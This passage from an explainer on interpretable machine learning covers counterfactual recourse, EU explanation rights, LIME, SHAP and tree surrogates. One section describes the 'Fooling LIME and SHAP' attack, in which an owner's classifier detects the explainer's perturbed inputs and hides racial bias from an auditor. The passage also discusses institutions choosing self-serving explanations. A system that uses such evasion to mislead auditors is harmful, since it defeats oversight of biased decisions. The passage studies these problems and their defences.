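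The overall colour of a picture also affected most of the programs. DeGrave and colleagues tested this directly, without a generator, by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope pictures and running the programs again. DeepDerm scored pinker pictures as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is strong evidence for the colour finding. Most of the other findings, such as the one about irregular pigment networks, could not be tested this way because there was no reliable way to change one feature without changing others.

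In ordinary photographs, the versions that each program rated malignant tended to have darker surrounding skin. This pattern was most frequent for the competition model, whose training pictures showed only light skin. The generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, so the audit cannot show which of the two affected the output. Relying on either could harm patients with dark skin, because cameras often reproduce dark skin tones poorly. The method also depends on what dermatologists can notice and describe, and a cue that appears in many pairs may have only a small effect on the output.

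Researchers have since made counterfactual images in other branches of medicine. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* adds signs of disease to pictures of a healthy retina while keeping the patient's pattern of blood vessels, and experts found the results realistic. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* also tests altered pictures of tumour tissue on three other classifiers. Their predictions changed in the intended direction, so the alterations were probably not tricks that worked on only one model. But the researchers had trained all three on the same collection of tissue images, so a misleading cue throughout that collection could have affected them all.

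## Counterfactuals as advice and as legal reasons

A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that it would have approved her with 10 thousand less debt, and still reject her when she pays off that amount and reapplies. The model treats income and debt as separate figures, but one may affect the other, and the lender may have changed its model in the meantime. Courts have also had to consider counterfactuals, because European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

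### From changed figures to actions

Suppose that the applicant in the invented credit model, who earns 40 thousand and owes 20 thousand, can pay off debt by selling work equipment one piece at a time, and each thousand she raises costs her 500 a year in earnings. If she pays off *c* thousand, her score is

$$\Big(40 - \frac{c}{2}\Big) - \frac{(20-c)^2}{10} - 30$$

This first reaches 0 when *c* is 15, which leaves her earning 32.5 thousand and owing 5 thousand. So she has to pay off 50% more than the counterfactual suggested.

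Dependence between features can also make success easier. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a customer with a salary of \$75,000 and \$25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least \$225,000, and hers comes to \$200,000. An ordinary counterfactual search would suggest \$25,000 more salary or \$5,000 more in the bank. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so

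$$B = 0.3\,S + U$$

where *S* is salary, *B* is the bank balance and *U* is everything else that affects the balance. To predict the effect of a pay rise, one first works out *U* from her present figures, which gives 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. One then puts in the new salary and recalculates the balance. At \$85,000 she would have \$28,000 in the bank, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000. A rise of \$10,000 is enough.

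Karimi and colleagues call such an action an intervention, which means setting one feature and letting everything that depends on it change too. They propose searching for the set of interventions that would change the decision with the least effort, instead of the nearest input that would change it. They also prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes affect none of the others. For example, farmers might follow a counterfactual and move their rice paddy 100 metres uphill, but the higher site would also be about 1°C colder, so the predicted yield might not improve.

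This approach also separates what people can change directly from what changes as a result. People can't directly raise their credit score, but it may rise after they save more. A search that forbids any change to the score would miss this effect, and one that lets the score change freely might produce advice to improve it without any steps for doing so.

On German credit data, the advice from an ordinary search was for a 32-year-old man to wait six years. The advice from the search for interventions was to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22. By Karimi and colleagues' measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, following the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than following the intervention advice with one type of model, and 65% more with another. Karimi and colleagues calculated these figures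 from causal equations fitted to the data by linear regression, so the estimates are only as reliable as the equations.

The main weakness of the approach is that it needs the true causal model, which Karimi and colleagues admit is rarely known. They reply that ordinary counterfactual advice also relies on a causal assumption, usually unstated, that the features don't affect one another. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method for finding actions with a high probability of success using only a causal graph, which shows which features affect each other but not by how much. A lender might be able to draw such a graph for income, savings and debt, but probably not for hundreds of features.

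*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the counterfactual algorithms of the time and concluded that they were not based on a causal theory and so produced spurious correlations. This criticism, like a similar one from Páez, is fair when the algorithms are used to give advice but too harsh when they are used to experiment on a model.

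Another hidden assumption is that each changed figure corresponds to a separate action. Karimi and colleagues take a counterexample from Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan's *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), in which a better-paid job changes both a person's income and their length of employment. If a lender rewards long service, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more may lose as many points for being new as she gains for the pay. Following the advice can also have drawbacks that the lender's form does not cover. The applicant who sells 15 thousand worth of equipment may get her loan but find it harder to run her business.

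### When the model changes first

Following advice takes time, and organisations often refit their models to newer data. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that recourse can stop working when the data change over time or between places, and that even retraining a model on the same data can have this effect. They study advice that stops working because people follow it.

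In one example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to get the degree or to become more active on GitHub. They would learn something from the degree, but they could use free tools to generate daily GitHub activity without improving their skills.

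Suppose 100 applicants have busy GitHub pages, 80 of them are qualified, and the company interviews any group in which at least half are qualified. It advises 100 rejected applicants, of whom only 10 are qualified, to become more active. All of them install a tool that makes their pages busy, then reapply. When the company refits its model, it finds that only 90 of the 200 people with busy pages, or 45%, are qualified. It therefore stops interviewing that group, which rejects the people who followed its advice a second time and also shuts out the good programmers it used to interview.

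König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if people who follow it and would then have been accepted by the old model are still accepted by the best refitted model. They prove that this holds whenever knowing what advice an applicant followed would not help to predict whether she is qualified, once her new features are known. The GitHub advice does not meet this condition, because an applicant who became active when the company told her to is less likely to be good at the job than one with an equally busy page who was active anyway.

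Karimi and colleagues' method can fail in the same way, because it still aims at the model's decision. For an applicant with features *x*, it looks for the cheapest action *a* such that

$$P(\text{model accepts} \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)) \ge t$$

where do(*a*) means that she carries out the action and *t* is the required probability of success. An alternative, improvement-focused recourse, replaces the model's decision with the thing the model is meant to predict:

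$$P(\text{applicant is qualified} \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)) \ge t$$

This method recommends the degree rather than the tool. In König and colleagues' experiments, its advice stayed valid in a wide range of settings, while advice from counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse often did not.

The better method demands more of everybody. Somebody has to know what makes a person qualified, and the applicant may have to study for years when a busier GitHub page would have got her an interview this month. A company could instead promise to judge returning applicants by the old model for a fixed period. That would protect those who followed its advice, but the company would interview more unqualified people. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) studied this kind of problem across whole populations in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*. According to König and colleagues, the paper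 showed that even the best possible classifier typically becomes less accurate when an organisation offers recourse.

### Advice or understanding

Karimi and colleagues put most weight on one of Wachter and colleagues' aims for counterfactuals, helping people obtain better decisions. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, think this emphasis has ethical drawbacks because institutions can choose whichever recourse suits them. They call this explanation hacking and argue that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding instead.

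In the example of the invented lender, the applicant would succeed with 10 thousand less debt or 30 thousand more income. Suppose her debt is on the lender's own high-interest credit card. The lender would rather she took a second job than paid off the card, so it tells her only about the income. Its statement is true, and she could confirm it by entering the higher figure. But she would not learn that reducing her debt would also work, and would have no reason to suspect that the lender had left out an option.

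If she understood that the score falls with the square of her debt, she could find the easier route herself. She could also ask whether the rule is fair, which a list of steps does not encourage. But a lender can be just as selective in an account meant to give understanding, by describing at length how income affects the score and hardly mentioning debt. This is easier to detect than selective advice about one person, which gives an outsider much less to test, because the account has consequences for many cases and anybody can test some of them.

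Some applicants will still prefer the advice. A woman who needs a van by next month may not care how the formula works, and a lender could reasonably give her several routes to approval along with a short description of the rule. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's objection is most convincing when the lender offers a single route and chooses it without consulting the applicant.

### What European law requires

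The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. If a company makes such a decision for a contract or with the person's consent, Article 22 lets that person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding in the way the articles are, so lawyers argued for years over whether a right to an explanation existed.

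In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it does. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found this information inadequate, and a court in Vienna that had to enforce the ruling asked the Court of Justice what information the company had to give her.

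The Court held that a person can require a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and the company must give one however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted the customer to receive the formula, her score on each factor and a list of other scores for comparison. On the Court's reasoning, even a complete and accurate log of a network's arithmetic would not satisfy the law.

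The judgment also allows the Vienna court to find that, for profiling of this kind, it could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. It does not oblige companies to provide this information. A single counterfactual may also fall short of the Court's general test, since lenders who apply different principles can truthfully give the same one. A table of the decisions she would have received at several incomes and debts would come much closer to meeting that test.

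According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court's view is closer to Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's position than to the idea of explanation as advice, because people can hardly contest a rule if they know only how to satisfy it.

Companies often answer requests like this by claiming a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that does this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever access would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

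The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right in Article 86. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. Under the Act as adopted, the article applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check the current consolidated text.

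In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine that today's local post-hoc methods would satisfy Article 86. They support this with a theorem about how little such explanations reveal about complex models. But Article 86 only requires explaining the main elements of one decision, which takes less than explaining the whole model. A court could accept an explanation that left most of the model unknown, as long as it was true and covered what mattered in the case.

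### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want it to work well, so the company has good reason to give the most helpful explanation it can. A bank that has refused a loan may expect the applicant to use its explanation against it, and so has good reason to give one that nobody can contest.

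Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can do this without lying, because post-hoc methods leave it so many choices. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The bank can also choose among equally good models. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model still worked on another. On breast cancer data, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature and another had none, although both models made similarly few errors.

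They conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, so nobody can call one post-hoc account more correct than another. This is too strong for counterfactuals, because a statement about what would have changed the decision is either true or false, even though many such statements can be true at once. Their evidence does show that the bank can choose which true counterfactuals to disclose.

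They also think that having an outside examiner check the explanations does not help. To check them, she must be able to query the model, but she can then test it directly for discrimination using data she chooses, which makes the bank's explanations redundant.

The best reply is that the examiner and the applicant need different things. Tests on thousands of cases can reveal that a model treats women worse than men, but one woman will not learn from them that the bank has recorded her debt as 20 thousand instead of 2 thousand. She might learn this from an explanation of her own decision. The explanation also commits the bank to a specific claim. If the bank states that it would have approved her with a debt of 10 thousand, an authority can check this with one query, and the Court's ruling on trade secrets gives authorities and courts a way to obtain the information they need.

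Regulators could also take some of the choices away from the bank. Under pre-registration, a safeguard that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh discuss, the bank would fix its method, including how it measures distance and how many counterfactuals it returns, before making any decisions. It could not then pick a convenient answer after seeing who had applied. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could supply more than a single explanation, for example by vouching that it also holds for all similar applicants. If the bank had to state the highest debt it would accept at each of several incomes, it would have much less room to mislead.

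Even with these measures, a bank could still choose a model whose explanations look harmless, because it could make that choice before registering anything. Bordt and colleagues accept that neither explanations nor regulation can remove all of this discretion. They see no way to remove it entirely except to forbid the black box and require an inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained model. Rudin recommends something close to this for high-stakes decisions.

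## Simple models fitted around one decision

A counterfactual shows an applicant one change that would have reversed a decision, but not how much each fact about her counted. Researchers estimate this with local surrogates, simple models that imitate an opaque one around a single case and give every feature a number. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). LIME's main rival, SHAP, also gives every feature a number, but with a different meaning.

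### How LIME works

Suppose a classifier has decided that a post in an online newsgroup is about atheism. LIME's program then

1. makes thousands of copies of the post, each with some words deleted at random;
2. runs every copy through the classifier and records the output;
3. gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original;
4. fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence or absence of a few words.

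For photographs, the program divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out. For tables, it alters the figures. Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the opaque model, *g* is the simple one, *z* is an altered copy and *z*′ records which words it still contains. The first term is the simple model's squared error, with the nearest copies counting most. The width σ sets how fast a copy's weight falls with distance. The weight is 0.37 at distance σ and about 0.02 at 2σ. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity. In the text experiments, it ruled out any model with more than a fixed number of words.

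LIME shows the user a short bar chart of words, coloured by the label each one supports. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' charts, the words that counted towards "atheism" included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was 94% accurate on other posts from the same collection, but only 57% accurate on web pages about religion from elsewhere. People without training in machine learning then used LIME charts to choose words to delete. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, and new people took over for each later round. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. This is good evidence that the charts were useful, because it does not depend on anybody's opinion of them.

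### A straight line through a curved rule

In the invented credit model, the applicant earns 40 thousand, owes 20 thousand and scores −30. If the program tries only applications very similar to hers, the best-fitting line is close to

$$s \approx -30 + (I - 40) - 4(D - 20)$$

She would see a coefficient of 1 for income and −4 for debt. Both are right for small changes, but the line gets worse as her debt falls:

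| Debt (thousands) | Score on the line | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −30 | −30 |
| 19 | −26 | −26.1 |
| 15 | −10 | −12.5 |
| 12.5 | 0 | −5.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

If she relied on the line, she would pay off 7.5 thousand, reapply with a debt of 12.5 thousand, and be refused again, because the lender's real limit at her income is 10 thousand.

The weighting causes this error. With a σ of 2 thousand, an application with a debt of 18 thousand has a weight of 0.37, while one with a debt of 10 thousand has a weight of less than a billionth. Applications near the lender's limit therefore have almost no effect on the line, although that is the part of the model she most needs to know about. Fitting a line to debts of 10, 15 and 20 thousand instead, with equal weights, would give a limit of about 10.3 thousand, which is nearly right. But choosing those debts requires knowing roughly where the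 limit is, and a counterfactual probe would find the limit directly.

She would not learn this from a fidelity score either. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, measures fidelity on the altered inputs around each case, and her line fits almost perfectly on inputs that close to her own. Fleisher defends LIME's models as idealisations, like the deliberately false simplifications in scientific models. That defence works if someone wants to know whether debt or income currently matters more to their score, but not if they are deciding how much debt to pay off.

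### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory for dividing what players have earned together. Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that each player's share should be the average amount they add when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier work that treated a model's features as the players and its output as the earnings. A feature "joins" when the program replaces a baseline value with the feature's real value.

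Suppose a courier's pricing model multiplies a parcel's weight by the number of zones it crosses. A parcel of 4 kilograms crossing 3 zones costs 12, and a baseline parcel of 1 kilogram crossing 1 zone costs 1, so there is a difference of 11 to share out. If weight joins first, the price goes from 1 to 4 and then, with distance, to 12, so weight adds 3 and distance 8. If distance joins first, the price goes from 1 to 3 and then to 12, so distance adds 2 and weight 9. The averages are 6 for weight and 5 for distance, which add up to 11. With more features, the same averaging gives

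$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* have their real values.

The 6 for weight is its share of the credit for the price, not the amount the price would change if the weight changed. At the real distance, one more kilogram would add 3, and cutting the parcel to 1 kilogram would save 9.

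In the credit model, a feature's share can differ greatly from its slope, even in sign. Compared with a baseline customer who earns 50 thousand, owes 10 thousand and scores 10, the applicant gets −10 for income and −30 for debt. Compared with one who earns 50 thousand, owes 30 thousand and scores −70, she gets −10 for income and +50 for debt. Both sets of numbers correctly add up to the difference between the baseline's score and hers. The +50 means only that she owes less than the baseline customer. More debt would still lower her score, because the slope for debt is −4 in both cases. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) makes the same point with the formula $x_1 - x_2^2$. At $x_2 = 4$, the slope for $x_2$ is −8, while its Shapley value is −3 if $x_2$ ranges evenly from 2 to 5 across the population and +12 if it ranges evenly from 2 to 8.

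Much of SHAP's appeal comes from Lundberg and Lee's proof that only Shapley values divide the output among the features in a way that meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. LIME's scores generally break at least one of these conditions because its weights are chosen by judgement. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values, and called this version Kernel SHAP.

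The theorem applies only once somebody has decided what a missing feature means. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that researchers have decided this in several ways and get different scores for the same prediction. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the average output among cases that share the known values, but in practice often estimate it as if the features were independent. Suppose two columns in a table are always equal and a model uses only the first. If both are 1 for the case being explained and 0 on average, knowing either column reveals the output. Lundberg and Lee's definition therefore gives each column half the credit, including the one the model doesn't use. Treating the columns as independent gives all the credit to the first, but requires running the model on cases that never occur.

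Exact scores also take a lot of computation, because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Seven features have 128 combinations and twenty have more than a million. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Programs therefore usually try a random sample of combinations.

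### The husky and wolf experiment

In the most famous test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

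They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's patches highlighted.

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
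|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large and shows that LIME can draw attention to a cue people have overlooked. But no comparison group simply looked at the photographs twice, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students never saw a sound classifier, and the highlighted patches might have made them distrust that one too. Snow is also easy to see and name, and 12 students had thought of it unaided. When Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps on less obvious cues, such as a slight blur, the maps did not reliably reveal them.

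### Different answers on different runs

Because LIME deletes words or changes figures at random, running it twice on the same case can give two different charts. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one patient, using a model trained on breast cancer data. Each run picked the five most important features, but only three appeared consistently, so a doctor who ran it once could not have known whether the other two were there by chance. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) dealt with this problem by running LIME 20 times for every case.

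*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes checking whether repeated runs select the same features and whether they give each feature a similar coefficient. In the energy study, LIME was very consistent for fault detection, but it varied more when a neural network predicted energy use for cases near the boundary between building types.

Taking more samples or averaging over many runs will reduce this kind of noise, but neither will correct the error from fitting a straight line to a curve. A million samples around the refused applicant would give the same coefficients every time, and she would still wrongly conclude that a debt of 12.5 thousand was low enough. Widening the neighbourhood can also steady the results, but it makes the local fit worse. *OptiLIME* (2020) automates this trade-off by searching for the most stable result that still fits well near the case.

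*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that LIME and SHAP scores were stable for a linear model but varied greatly between very similar inputs for a small neural network. This variation may be a fault in the methods, or it may accurately reflect erratic behaviour in the network. Measuring the stability of the scores isn't enough to tell which.

### Hiding a racist classifier

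Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a model's owner could use the altered inputs to deceive an auditor. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered inputs, which often look quite unlike real cases. The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart and used it to switch between two classifiers. When an input looked like a real defendant's record from the COMPAS data, the system predicted high risk if the person was African American and low risk otherwise. When an input looked altered, the system based its prediction on a decoy feature unrelated to race.

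On the COMPAS data, LIME ranked the decoy above race for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the attack changed race's coefficient from −0.42 to 0.0. LIME also ranked the decoy above the sensitive feature for every community in a dataset on US crime, and for 91% of applicants in a German credit dataset, where the hidden classifier used gender. The attack on SHAP pushed the sensitive feature out of first place for 84% of COMPAS defendants, 100% of communities and 85% of credit applicants. With two decoys, it succeeded for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's rule that the scores must add up, which tends to spread credit over several features.

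On real cases, the deceptive systems mostly gave the same answers as the openly biased classifier. The system built to fool LIME always matched it, and the systems built to fool SHAP matched it 75% to 91% of the time. Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood made no difference. However, the system built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor has some reason to run both.

Comparing the model's decisions for African American defendants and everyone else on real records would have been a simpler and better check. It would have revealed the discrimination at once, because the model labelled every real African American defendant "high risk" and nobody else. The attack is most dangerous to an auditor who has only the model and a chart, with no real records to compare.

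### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried mostly about differences in which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

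The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. The methods disagreed much more on some kinds of data than on others. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top features. But when the features were single pixels, the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input) had a correlation of 0.001.

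Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found between explanation methods seems to arise because the methods measure different things. They suggest another cause, that complex models may lead different methods to "differently false explanations". On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline. As the refused applicant's −4 and +50 show, a slope and a contribution can have opposite signs when both are correct. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) likewise attributes differences between derivatives and Shapley values to curvature and to interactions between features. Differences in what the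 methods measure can't account for all the disagreement, and LIME's random sampling can certainly add to it.

How people resolve disagreements is more worrying. In a second study, 25 researchers and data scientists compared pairs of charts for COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input only 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and almost a third were that a chart matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for finding a model's faults, because a chart that shows the model relying on a strange cue will look wrong. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary rules or do not know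 what to do, is based on these 14 people.

### Repairs and replacements

Knab and colleagues list nearly 50 variants of LIME and sort them by the problem they address, such as poor fit, instability or slowness. The developers of about half the variants have not released their code, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to say which variant is best.

Several recent methods replace the straight line. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) presents HF-LIME, which fits a non-linear model and had lower error than LIME with three types of classifier on data about diabetes and wine. Its error also varied less, although that does not mean it produces the same explanation on every run. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees because a surrogate must be flexible enough to follow the opaque model's boundary. An older variant, QLIME, fits a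 quadratic model, which would recover the squared debt in the credit formula and give the applicant the correct limit of 10 thousand. However, a more flexible surrogate is harder to read.

Changing where the samples come from can also help. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local model from pairs of adversarial inputs, which tend to lie close to where the decision changes. This should reduce the error that misled the applicant. Anchors, a method by LIME's inventors, searches for a rule that keeps the decision fixed instead of giving coefficients. For the applicant, "income at most 40 thousand and debt above 10 thousand" would be such a rule, because the lender refuses everyone it covers.

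None of these changes is designed to stop a dishonest owner, but *SHLIME* (2025) directly targets the attack on LIME and SHAP. The original experiments suggest that any defence must prevent the detector from telling invented cases from real ones, because both methods correctly ranked race first when it could not. Variants that draw their samples from a model of the real data should therefore be harder to fool, provided the owner did not supply the data.

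Of the faults in these explanations, a better surrogate is least likely to fix disagreement between methods, because some of it comes from the methods measuring different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the opaque model so that different methods agree about it, but this changes the model instead of explaining the one people already use. For a finished model, a practitioner would do better to decide first whether she wants a slope, a share of credit relative to a stated baseline, or the point at which the decision changes, and then check the answer by running the model on a few real cases.

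## Simple models that imitate a whole system

LIME and SHAP describe how an opaque model treated one applicant, but a regulator or developer usually wants to know how it treats applicants in general. Researchers therefore fit a global surrogate, a single simple model that imitates the opaque one across its whole range of inputs. Most global surrogates are decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, or rule lists, which apply the first rule that fits the case. Both are easy to read, but it is harder to know how much of their content is true of the original model.

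### Growing a tree from a model's answers

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described an influential early method called TREPAN in the mid-1990s. An ordinary tree-building program learns from past cases and their real outcomes. TREPAN learns from a neural network's answers, whether or not they are right. The program

1. labels every training case with the network's answer;
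2. looks for the question that best separates cases with different answers, and splits the cases accordingly;
3. does the same within each group, inventing extra cases that belong there and running them through the network, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for every split;
4. stops splitting a group when nearly all its cases get the same answer, and stops altogether at 15 questions.

TREPAN's main advantage is that it can invent cases and label them with the network's predictions. An ordinary tree-building program with records of 303 heart patients may have only nine or ten left in each group after five questions, so it has little data for choosing the later questions. TREPAN can invent as many more patients as it needs.

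TREPAN works first on the group where a further split could correct the most errors. It ranks the groups by

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

where reach is the share of all cases that end up in the group. A group with 60% of the cases and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.06. One with 20% of the cases and a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.10, so TREPAN splits it first.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the original give the same answer. For a surrogate *g*, an opaque model *f* and *n* test cases,

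$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the outputs are numbers instead of labels, researchers measure how close they are. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares answers with the truth. A surrogate that copies all of a bad model's mistakes has perfect fidelity.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks, with these results on new cases:

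| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees grown directly from the data and at most three percentage points less accurate than the networks. Anyone who can accept that loss could make decisions with the tree instead of the network, which would satisfy Rudin's demand for models that people can read.

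### A rule that is right eight times out of ten

Ten applicants to the invented lender show how a surrogate can fail. The lender approves applicants who score at least 0, and the simplest useful surrogate is "approve if debt is at most 10 thousand".

| Income | Debt | Score | Lender | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | −30 | refuse | refuse |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | approve | approve |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | approve | approve |
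| 60 | 20 | −10 | refuse | refuse |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | **approve** | **refuse** |
| 30 | 10 | −10 | **refuse** | **approve** |
| 70 | 10 | 30 | approve | approve |
| 50 | 20 | −20 | refuse | refuse |
| 90 | 30 | −30 | refuse | refuse |
| 35 | 5 | 2.5 | approve | approve |

A tree-building program would find this rule by itself. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) choose each question by how much it reduces Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each answer's share. The lender approves five of the ten, so the impurity starts at 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Splitting at a debt of 10 thousand gives two groups of five, each with four answers of one kind and one of the other. Each group has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18. The best split on income reduces it by only about 0.06.

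The rule's fidelity is 80%, but it varies with income. The rule matches the lender for all seven applicants with incomes from 35 to 70 thousand, but for only one of the other three. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) measures fidelity separately for each rule, because each rule covers only some of the cases. This is sensible, but it would not help here, because the rule matches the lender for four of the five applicants with low debts and four of the five with high debts. The pattern appears only when somebody sorts the applicants by income, which the rule does not use.

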